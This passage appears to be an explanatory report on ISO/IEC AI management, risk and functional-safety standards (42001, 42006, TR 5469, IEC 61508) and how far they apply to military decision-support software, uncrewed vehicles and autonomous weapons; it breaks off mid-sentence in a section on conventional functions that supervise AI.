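# ISO/IEC standards for AI safety and assurance, and whether they can be applied to military systems

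## What the standards, safety cases and military systems in question are

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards that companies and governments worldwide use for products as varied as shipping containers and nuclear plant instruments. They have had a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017. Its documents cover how organisations should manage AI and how engineers should test AI systems, keep them under control and limit the harm they can do. Armed forces are also buying AI and need a way to decide when a system is safe enough to use.

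Whether these standards can be applied to military systems depends on what they require, how much meeting them contributes to a safety case, and whether that contribution remains in armed conflict, where an enemy is trying to make the system fail. A safety case is the written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Who writes the standards

IEC, which deals with electrical and electronic technology, was founded in 1906 and ISO in 1947. Both are based in Geneva, and neither belongs to the United Nations or to any government. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. ANSI, the American member of ISO, is a private non-profit organisation, while the Chinese member is a state agency. ISO and IEC state in their 2021 drafting rules that their documents are meant to help "international trade and communication". Many of the documents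 concern safety, but ISO and IEC were not set up to decide what an army may field.

A joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, JTC 1, handles information technology, and its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. SC 42 first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). It covers terminology, data, trustworthiness, testing, governance and ethics, and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose products are starting to contain AI. In 2023 it agreed to form a joint group with one of these, IEC subcommittee 65A, which is responsible for IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

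Rival powers share the work. ANSI runs the secretariat, and in late 2024 the leaders of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. ISO's long list of committees and outside organisations with a formal link to SC 42 covers railways, radiotherapy, financial services, lifts and cinematography. It also includes the European Commission and a European body for civil aviation equipment, but no defence ministry or military alliance. Defence engineers could still take part, since each national body picks its own experts, but the list is a fair guide to whose problems reach the committee.

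Each country has one vote. A single set of procedures for both organisations took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May; AI standards published before then followed older rules. The new procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026) distinguish participating members, who must vote and contribute, from observers, who may comment. Experts from the participating countries draft the text in a working group, acting in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. The committee then comments on drafts, for at least eight weeks each time, until its chair judges that there is consensus. A determined objector has a right to be heard at this stage but cannot veto the draft. Every national body, whether or not it took part in the work, can then vote during a twelve-week period. If the text changes in substance after that, there is a further vote.

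A draft passes when at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A draft can therefore have enough support from participating members and still fail. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote. If 24 of the 30 participating members vote yes, the draft meets the first condition. But if the other six vote no, along with five of the ten other countries, 11 of the 40 votes are against and the draft fails. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. A successful ballot shows that most national bodies found the text acceptable, but it does not measure whether the standard makes anything safer.

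### Which documents contain requirements

ISO/IEC standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ISO/IEC define a requirement as "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", with no deviation, by anyone who claims to conform to the document. For example, "the operator shall log every manual override" binds anyone who claims conformity, but would not if "shall" were replaced with "should". The drafting rules also ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because no inspector could check them, though checkable criteria are harder to write for a neural network than for a bolt.

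ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and not all of them can contain a "shall".

| Type | When a committee uses it | Can it contain requirements? | Votes needed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Countries can agree on a full standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard is out of reach | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members voting |
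| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | The market needs a document urgently | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting |
| Technical Report (TR) | The committee wants to pass on information, such as a survey or the state of the art | No | Simple majority of participating members voting |

Going by ISO's voting rules, a Technical Specification (TS) has broader consensus behind it than a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). ISO describes the reverse on its help pages, but the voting rules are the better guide. Within six years of publishing a PAS, the committee must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

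Technical Reports are the most likely to mislead a buyer, because they cannot contain requirements or even recommendations. ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's document on AI in safety systems, therefore only provides information, and a supplier who advertises "compliance with TR 5469" has claimed nothing that an auditor could check. SC 42 evidently saw this gap. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, it agreed in April 2023 to ballot a new project on the same subject with "Requirements" in the title. Full International Standards do not always set requirements either. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk, gives guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work.

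Conformity means meeting the requirements of a standard. An organisation can declare its own conformity or pay an outside body to audit and certify it. ISO does not issue certificates. A certificate's value depends on what the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, shows that an organisation's processes meet the standard, but it does not show how any particular system performs.

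ISO/IEC state that their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A defence ministry can, for example, cite a standard in a contract, and the supplier then has to follow it. European machinery law uses standards less coercively. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how manufacturers use officially recognised ("harmonised") standards to show that they comply with the EU's Machinery Directive. Although laws can refer to standards, the drafting rules forbid committees to write legal requirements into them, so readers should not expect to find international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, in an ISO/IEC standard.

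### Safety, and the argument for it

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write about safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, a lower bar than the everyday sense of doing no harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. The tolerable level of risk depends on the context and on the current values of society, so a family car and a fighter aircraft can both be safe in this sense with very different accident rates. The definition is hard to apply to weapons because a missile that strikes its target does harm by design. Guide 51 does not specify whose injuries count, so whoever assesses the missile has to decide that first.

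Functional safety is the narrower part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Adler and Klaes explain that the designer of a machine with dangerous moving parts should first try to remove the danger, for instance with a less powerful engine. If some danger remains, the next step is a light barrier that shuts the machine down, and the last is a warning sign. Only the light barrier is a matter of functional safety, because it has to detect something and react. It can fail by not tripping when someone reaches in, and sometimes by stopping the machine at the wrong moment. IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with stricter requirements where the risk is higher.

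Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, and also the work of producing that confidence through tests, analysis, inspection and records of use. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) adopts a broader definition of AI safety assurance, under which a system's outputs must also be explainable, ethical and fair. The narrower sense is enough here. According to the paper, engineers can state their assumptions explicitly in a conventional program, but many of a trained model's assumptions lie in its training data, where nobody wrote them out, so the evidence has to come from data as well. Training the model further for a new task changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so earlier proofs and validation no longer apply.

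Evidence also holds only for certain conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work and has been shown to work. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might be dry motorways in daylight below a given speed. Some systems operate in a controlled environment. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical controls limit human access to the tracks and signals direct the traffic. A self-driving car has no such protection. McDermid and colleagues add that it is unrealistic to assume a system will always stay inside its ODD, so its designers have to plan for what it does outside.

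McDermid and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular application and operating environment. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any claim, including security or reliability. The application and environment matter because the hazards depend on them. The same humanoid robot could help residents in a retirement home or work in a factory, but the hazards would differ enough that the argument for one place could not simply be reused for the other.

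Safety cases developed largely in British industrial regulation. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators explain to the regulator why their own installations were safe. Nuclear sites and chemical plants already had similar duties, and regulations made in 1992 imposed one on offshore operators. The requirement was meant to make operators think through the particular dangers of their own platforms, which following general rules had not made them do. British defence procurement also adopted the method.

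An assurance case differs from a checklist of requirements in that its author has to write the reasoning down: a top-level claim, the smaller claims that support it, the evidence for each and the assumptions behind each step. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that every document and test the standard requires is there, but as Adler and Klaes point out, the reason those items add up to safety stays implicit. It depends on assumptions that the standard's drafters made, for example that safety functions are simple and do not have to interpret a complicated scene. When such an assumption stops being true, a system can pass every check and still be dangerous.

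Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The safety argument for the camera depends on the assumption that a worker's body heat shows through whatever the worker is wearing. Once that assumption is written down, a reviewer can challenge it, and the operator can restrict what people wear on site. A military operator cannot control what an enemy wears, and soldiers wear heat-masking camouflage to defeat such cameras. Writing out the argument exposes this problem but does not solve it. Somebody competent also has to judge each argument on its merits, which is slower than checking a list and makes it easier for a persuasive but bad case to be accepted.

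### Three kinds of military system

Military AI systems vary too much for a single answer on whether the standards can be applied to them. Decision-support software gives people information or advice. For example, a program might go through drone video and mark on a commander's map the vehicles it classifies as enemy tanks. It does not move or fire anything, so it can cause harm only through an officer who trusts a wrong mark or overlooks a missing one. Its safety therefore depends on how people use it at least as much as on how often it is right.

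An uncrewed vehicle or aircraft without weapons is much closer to a civil product. A driverless truck carrying water and fuel to a forward position can run somebody over, as can one in a commercial port, so both need working brakes and sensors that detect people. But the military truck may also have to drive on cratered roads with its satellite navigation jammed, among people who want to stop it.

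Some weapons select and engage targets themselves. One example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until its sensors pick up a signal matching an enemy radar and then dives on it without anyone approving that particular strike. Part of its safety is ordinary engineering, such as making sure the warhead does not go off in storage or on the launcher. Its choice of target raises a separate problem, because the munition can destroy a radar beside a crowded school even when every component works as designed. Whether such an attack is lawful depends on IHL and cannot be determined by testing the components.

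These categories describe uses, so a product can move from one to another. If an army mounts a gun on the supply truck and installs software that picks targets and fires, the truck moves into the same category as the loitering munition, and the safety case for hauling water no longer covers it.

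## What the management, risk and impact standards require

ISO/IEC 42001 is the SC 42 standard that organisations can be certified against. It is a management system standard, which means it covers an organisation's processes, and it has the same layout as two older ones, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Of the documents that accompany it, some give guidance on work that 42001 requires, one sets requirements for auditors, and one, from outside SC 42, covers ethical values in design. For all but the last, the table gives the editions that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) listed in October.

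| Document | Edition | Subject | Requirements or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | AI risk | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | 2022 | The duties of boards and other governing bodies | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | The effects of an AI system on people and societies | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Bodies that certify organisations to 42001 | Requirements |
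| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 | 2022 | Ethical values in system design | Requirements |

The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard in March 2026, with its text unchanged, and national bodies had until September to adopt it. Certification does not by itself show that a firm complies with the EU's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the legal presumption of compliance will come from meeting a separate set of European standards, which were still in draft.

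### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) contain the requirements. Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to identify which AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and in what role. It must also decide which outside parties have a stake in those systems and which of their demands it will meet. It must then define and document the scope of its management system, which can cover one product line and exclude the rest.

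Many of the requirements oblige an organisation to make a decision but don't specify what it should decide. For example, every organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". A missile manufacturer can conform by considering the question and concluding that climate change is not relevant.

Clause 5 puts duties on top management, so an engineering team cannot meet it alone. Top management must adopt an AI policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It must also provide the resources and name someone with the authority to keep the organisation in conformity and report back on how the management system is performing.

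Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements relevant to safety. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. It selects measures for the risks that need treatment, and a designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. The clause also requires a process for assessing how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The organisation must also set objectives for its AI work and plan any changes to the management system.

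"Risk" has a wider meaning here than in safety engineering. Guide 51 counts only harm, whereas 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The maker of a loitering munition could therefore list a missed radar, a late delivery and a bystander's death in the same risk register. A note in 42001 lets an organisation use the Guide 51 definition if that suits its sector. A defence buyer concerned with safety should find out which definition the supplier used.

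The remaining clauses cover how the organisation carries out and maintains the plan. Clause 7, on support, covers competent staff, communication and controlled documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat its risk and impact assessments at intervals and after significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to measure results, audit itself and report the findings to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct failures to meet the standard and deal with their causes. If the software in a driverless truck begins to miss pedestrians at dusk, the measurements under clause 9 should reveal the problem, and the organisation should then look for the cause. But the organisation decides what to measure, and it may not notice the problem if it never measures performance at dusk.

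*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks clauses 4 to 10 down into 159 questions that an auditor could ask, and answers them all for an imaginary maker of mobile robots. Of the answers, 127 concern how the organisation as a whole is run, and only 32 concern a particular layer of the robots, such as the sensors, the communications or the decision-making software.

### Controls and the statement of applicability

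A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, from a staff policy to an emergency stop. ISO/IEC warn in a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Annex A of 42001 is a reference list of 38 controls under nine objectives (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026). The counts below follow RiskProfs, a consultancy. The examples come from a comparison of the final draft of 42001 with guidance by NIST, the US standards institute.

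| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review of the AI policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and groups |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Verification and validation |
| Data | 5 | Where the data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Communication of incidents |
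| Use of AI systems | 3 | Intended use of the system |
| Suppliers, customers and other third parties | 3 | Checks on suppliers |

The life-cycle group of controls is the closest to engineering. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. The control on verification and validation requires a firm that adopts it to have such tests and document them. It sets no maximum error rate, and could hardly do so, since the same control has to apply to both a chatbot and a driverless truck.

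An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first works out which controls its own risks call for, then compares them with the annex to see whether it has missed any. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reason for each inclusion and exclusion. A firm that buys a finished vision model and never trains one might leave out the control on preparing data. An organisation can also add its own controls, and a weapons maker would probably need to, because none of the 38 controls' names mentions an enemy trying to fool the system.

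The statement is usually more useful to a buyer than the certificate. If a supplier has excluded the control on event logs, it has to give a reason in the statement, and the buyer can dispute that reason. But the standard requires the supplier to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a buyer who wants to see the full statement should write that into the contract.

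### How two organisations with different limits can both conform

Suppose a commercial port and an army use the same driverless truck, and tests suggest it would hit a person about once every million kilometres. The port's criteria allow one such collision every 10 million kilometres, while the army's criteria allow one every 100,000 kilometres because its human drivers come under fire on the same route and the army considers their deaths the greater danger.

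The port has to act on the risk, for example by lowering the speed limit and fencing off the route, and then reassess. The army can accept the truck as it is if the designated manager signs for the remaining risk. Both conform to 42001 if each has recorded its criteria, assessment, controls and approval and meets the other clauses, even though the army is running the truck at ten times the collision rate the port would tolerate.

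This freedom has limits. Both organisations must consider the consequences for individuals and societies, so an army that left villagers along the road out of its assessment would not conform. Both must also use a method that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. But no clause would allow an auditor to fail the army merely because one collision in 100,000 kilometres seems too many. This is deliberate, and probably unavoidable in a standard meant to cover every sector, but it means a buyer cannot determine which of two trucks is safer by comparing certificates.

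### Guidance on risk, impact and values

ISO/IEC 23894 helps an organisation carry out the risk work that 42001 requires. It takes its process from ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management. For the program from the previous section that marks enemy tanks on a commander's map, the team would first describe who will use it and where, and set risk criteria. It would then identify what could go wrong, such as a farmer's lorry being marked as a tank. Next it would analyse how often that might happen and what an officer would do with the wrong mark, and compare the risk with the criteria. If the risk were too high, the team might require a second source before anyone acts on a mark. Throughout, it would consult the people affected, watch for changes and keep records. The standard also lists sources of risk that are typical of AI, such as a lack of transparency. Nobody can be certified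 against it, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes.

ISO/IEC 38507, the companion standard for governing bodies, advises boards of directors and their equivalents on what the use of AI means for their own responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it on how much risk an organisation should be willing to take. In the truck example, the army and the port made this decision differently. ISO/IEC 38507 helps a board make the decision knowingly but does not set the level of risk.

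ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how and when to assess the impact that an AI system and its foreseeable applications can have on individuals and societies, and on how to document the result (IEC, 2025). The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), includes a classification of harms and benefits and an assessment template. An ordinary safety analysis of the map program might cover only its users, but an impact assessment would also cover the farmer, who never uses the program and may not know it exists. 42005, too, contains no requirements, and it sets no level of harm at which a project must stop. The obligation to assess impacts comes from 42001, and the organisation decides how to act on the results.

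The engineering association IEEE published ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 in 2021 as IEEE 7000, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. It applies to any engineered system, with or without AI, and sets requirements for the design process, not for the finished product. The project team first describes how people will use the system and identifies those it will affect. In a step called value elicitation, the team then identifies the values at stake by asking about benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties. It ranks these values, turns them into requirements that engineers can implement and check, and keeps a record linking each requirement to the value behind it.

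For the map program, the officers and lawyers consulted might name accountability, and the team could then require the software to log who confirmed each mark before a strike. The method is more specific than anything in 42001 about how to turn a moral concern into a design feature. Its weakness in a military setting is that an army cannot consult the inhabitants of a town it may one day fight in, as a hospital can consult patients, so somebody has to speak for them. The standard also leaves the ranking of values to the organisation, so two teams could follow it faithfully and still build very different systems.

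### Who audits the organisation

ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the rules for bodies that certify organisations to 42001. It adds to an older standard for all management system auditors. ISO (2025) lists it as a first edition, published in July 2025, so firms certified before then were certified without it.

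To remain independent, a certification body may not advise a client on its AI management system, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out the client's internal audits, whatever they are called. It also may not outsource certification work. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Leaders of audit teams need experience of three 42001 audits, but during a transition period that runs into 2027, three information security audits are enough. Some of the people now leading AI audits may therefore have previously audited only information security.

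Each auditor must also know the terminology, technology and risks of the client's sector. For a missile maker, that presumably means understanding guided weapons, and few certification bodies are likely to have many auditors who do.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client whether it will withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors need that material, they must not start until the client arranges access. A company with a classified programme can hire auditors who have security clearance, or it can leave the programme outside the declared scope. The second option is cheaper, but the resulting certificate, though valid, does not cover the programme.

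### What a certificate shows

A 42001 certificate covers only the processes that an outside body audited within a declared scope. It typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. Under 42006, the certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

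It is unclear how many defence suppliers hold such a certificate, but those of civil firms show what a military buyer should look for. The certificate that the Danish company Auditdata (2026) received in April covers its use of AI in consulting and internal work, and to support software development and the operation and improvement of its products. It refers to version 2 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026, and carries the notice about labelling. An arms manufacturer's certificate with the same scope might cover a coding assistant in the office but not target recognition.

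A certificate's scope can also name specific products. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a supplier of biometric door-entry systems has a certificate covering the AI in two named series of devices and a software platform. A buyer who wants to know how often the devices let the wrong person in still has to ask for test results.

A road accident illustrates the difference. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve and colleagues trace the accident partly to the car's failure to track the pedestrian's position and partly to control software that chose an unsafe response. They do not describe Cruise as certified, but a 42001 audit of any such company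 would examine how it decides what to test and who reviews the results. The auditors would not have to test how the car behaves with a dummy underneath it, although that kind of test would have exposed the fault.

Product certification is a separate activity, covered by ISO/IEC 17065. 42006 allows a product certification scheme to take a 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating checks, but the scheme still needs evidence about the product. For AI with a safety function, the relevant technical documents include ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor.

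### Accountability or paperwork

The best argument for 42001 is that it makes somebody answerable. If the army's truck hits a villager, investigators can find the criterion, the assessment and the name of the manager who accepted the risk. Without a management system they may find only a contract and some test reports that nobody was responsible for reading. IEC (2023) lists traceability and the ability to demonstrate responsible use among the standard's benefits. A certificate can at least give a defence ministry with many small suppliers the cheap way it needs to screen out firms that do not know which of their products contain AI.

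The cost is lower for firms that already run similar management systems. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK first mapped the requirements of 42001 onto its existing systems, including those for quality, information security and health and safety, when it introduced an AI assistant. This avoids duplicated work, but it also gives a firm with a good compliance department a head start, regardless of the quality of its AI.

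Critics object that management standards reward paperwork, and the imaginary robot maker in Surve and colleagues' *CEDAR-42001* shows how this could happen. The company has good conventional safety engineering, with an independent emergency stop and tested stopping distances, but weak control of its AI. It does not monitor how its models perform in service, has never defined how humans should oversee the robots, and leaves the network that carries stop commands outside the scope of its management system. Its statement of applicability lists some controls as implemented although there is no sign of them in operation.

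The company still met 143 of the 159 requirements, or 90%. The researchers then scored the evidence for each of the 143 on monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system, and only 49 reached their "high assurance" grade. Under four other ways of setting the grade, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

These figures don't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers invented the company and chose the thresholds. A real certification body would also have made the company correct its seven major nonconformities before issuing a certificate. The example still shows that a requirement can be met on thin evidence. Under the standard, a control that exists only on paper is a failure to conform, but whether the auditor notices depends on how far the audit goes beyond the documents.

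Nobody can yet say with confidence whether certification makes AI systems fail less often. Accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research suggesting that adopting 42001 can improve an organisation's AI governance practices, but the standard directly requires such practices, and improving them does not necessarily reduce accidents. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) examine both how organisations build their systems and how the systems turn out, because neither is enough on its own. They accept the common view that good processes lead to better systems, but say that proving it would take long-term studies across several fields.

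## What the technical standards on safety, robustness and control require

Engineers use IEC 61508 to judge how reliably a driverless truck will stop for somebody in its path. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as a basic functional safety standard for all kinds of industry. Some industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. IEC 61508 has the numerical limits that 42001 lacks, but its drafters had in mind software that people specify and write. Much of SC 42's technical work deals with software that people train instead.

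### IEC 61508 and its failure limits

IEC 61508 organises safety work as a lifecycle of 16 phases, from concept to disposal. For a driverless truck in a port, the team first describes the truck and the site. It then analyses the hazards, such as hitting a docker, and writes safety requirements, for example that the truck must stop before it reaches a person. It allocates each requirement to a safety function, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes. While some engineers build the function, others plan how to install, validate and maintain it. The team then validates the installed function against the requirements. If it later modifies the system, it returns to whichever phase the change affects.

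Each safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail. The limits take two forms, depending on how often the function has to act.

| SIL | Needed at most once a year: average probability of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
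| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

If a fuel tank would overflow once every 10 years without an automatic shut-off, and the operator can tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years, the shut-off may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. A truck's person detector has to act far more often, so the hourly limits apply to it. At SIL 2, it must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 100 trucks, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would reach a million hours in two and a half years.

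Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, which means they come from a fault in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 does not require a calculated rate for systematic failures. Instead, Part 3 lists development techniques and recommends more rigorous ones as the SIL rises. If an AI system misses a man in a grey coat on camera while its hardware is working correctly, the failure is systematic, and the hardware calculation need not include it.

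Many of the techniques in part 3 start from a specification. If a requirement states that the truck must stop when an object comes within five metres, an engineer can point to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. A trained network has no separate code for each requirement. The requirement itself can also be hard to specify. ISO/IEC TR 5469, SC 42's report on AI in safety systems, gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, because it is hard to define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report in full.

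In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the specification, which undermines two common safeguards. In ordinary software, engineers can usually verify the fix for each hazard separately. But adding pictures of wheelchair users to a training set may make a neural network worse at detecting cyclists, because both abilities depend on the same weights. Testers of ordinary software also check that their tests run every branch of the program. A neural network has hardly any branches, since it does much the same arithmetic on every image, so testing it on a few pictures can run nearly all the code but reveal little about what the network will miss.

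TR 5469 reviews each technique in part 3. Most still work for the libraries, compilers and chips that run a network, but coding standards and some kinds of analysis are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Part 3 also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, a provision that was under review when TR 5469 came out in 2024.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. The AI can be part of a safety function, as when a neural network that processes camera images triggers a truck's brakes. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a laser scanner stops a truck that a neural network is steering. Or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function, for instance to help write a brake controller's code. In each case, the system needs the same level of safety as it would without AI.

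The report then classifies AI on two scales. The usage level describes how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within the safety-related system, which can act on it automatically | A camera network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works within the safety-related system but cannot make automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the brake controller |
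| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that helps to design automatic braking |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions possible | A tool that helps to design a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A steering network whose driving style determines how often the emergency brake has to act |
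| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because the designers have isolated it | A route planner on a separate computer |

The technology class describes how far known methods can reduce the risk from the AI. Class I means existing functional safety standards are enough. Class II means they are not, but engineers can identify further methods to fill the gap. Class III means nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can contain parts in different classes. For example, the software libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

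The report refers readers to the risk reduction concepts of existing standards for Class I and for anything at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs "an appropriate set of requirements", which the team has to work out itself. The report has no solution for Class III at those levels. It restricts levels A1 to C to AI that has stopped learning before it enters service. A truck that retrains its own person detector on the road is therefore not covered unless the detector has no influence on safety.

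The classes describe the state of knowledge, so a model can move from Class III to Class II when somebody invents a better test. A supplier can also interpret the classes in its own favour more easily than a failure rate, because the supplier judges whether the available methods are good enough.

This scheme fits some military systems better than others. It fits the unarmed supply truck well, because braking for a person is clearly a safety function. In a loitering munition, recognising an enemy radar is the mission rather than a safety function, so the scheme would cover a separate function that calls off the attack when it detects people nearby. The program that marks enemy tanks on a commander's map controls no equipment and has no safe state to return to, so its errors are mostly outside functional safety even though they can cause deaths.

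### Properties and risk factors

TR 5469 groups the properties that make AI risky under six headings. The first is the level of automation, since a highly automated system can behave unexpectedly when nobody is able to notice. Adding a human supervisor does not always help. In the report's example, a driver who has not noticed black ice cannot see why the car is driving so cautiously and takes over.

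Transparency and explainability also matter, because engineers cannot easily trace why a neural network made a decision. A clear explanation can still be inaccurate or incomplete.

The operating environment may be too complex to specify in full, and it changes. Data drift means that the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for example when winter comes or a technician fits a different sensor. Concept drift means that the right answer for the same input changes. For example, if a factory speeds up a machine, the same measured distance from it may no longer be safe.

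Another risk is that attackers can change an image in ways a person would not notice but that cause a network to misread it. They can also cause misreadings by putting stickers on a physical object. Such attacks often work on networks other than the one they were built for. TR 5469 suggests that a team may sometimes leave out protection if the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. An army could rarely use this exemption, because an enemy's attack on a truck, for example, could cause it to run over a villager. TR 5469 covers how to keep a system safe during an attack on its AI, but not how to control the attackers.

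The remaining headings are hardware and maturity. Studies cited in the report found that deep networks are not very vulnerable to brief hardware errors. Risks are easier to identify in mature technology, although familiarity can also make people careless.

### Classifying one detector

An annex to TR 5469 gives the example of a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional code turns the result into a three-dimensional picture and checks whether anything is too close. If so, it signals the motor to stop.

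1. The team marks off the AI. Only the distance network and its output count, because existing standards cover the cameras, the checking code and the motor signal.
2. It sets the usage level. The network is part of the protective stop, and the robot acts on its output without asking anyone, so the level is A1.
3. It checks whether existing standards are enough. They may cover the software libraries, but they do not cover the trained weights, so the network is not Class I.
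4. It lists the properties that the network needs. The annex asks whether the team can specify the task and verify the results, whether the network will cope with a new warehouse or with disturbed images, and whether people can understand its output and its design.
5. It looks for methods and criteria for each property at three stages: collecting data, training and producing outputs. To verify the outputs, for instance, it has to define a correct answer, the range of inputs to test and a rule for when testing is complete.
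6. It assigns the class. If the team finds adequate methods for every property, the network is Class II. If an essential one has none, it is Class III.

The annex classifies the robot's network as A1 and Class II. It analyses only one property in detail, verification of the outputs, and states that the same analysis applies to the others. Its criteria include measures for single pixels, whole images and sequences of images, but the annex gives no values for these measures. Elsewhere the report recommends deriving the size of a test set from the target failure rate and a chosen confidence level.

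If an army put the same network into its supply truck, the usage level would still be A1, but the class would be less certain. A warehouse operator can list the likely obstacles and control the lighting. On a road near the front, people may be camouflaged or lying in a ditch, and the team would need a credible way to test for such cases before it could call the network Class II.

### Conventional functions that supervise the AI

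A team can also change the design so that less depends on the network. TR 5469 favors an architecture that tolerates AI failures over one that relies only on better AI, and describes three approaches that designers can combine.

One approach is to switch to a simpler back-up when a monitor detects trouble. The back-up may be another controller or a switch that cuts the power. The monitor can compare incoming images with the training data, check whether outputs stay within known limits, or measure the network's confidence. Confidence is the weakest of these signals because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

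Another approach is to let the network choose only among safe actions. Suppose a neural network picks the truck's speed and a conventional function caps it so that the truck can always stop in time:

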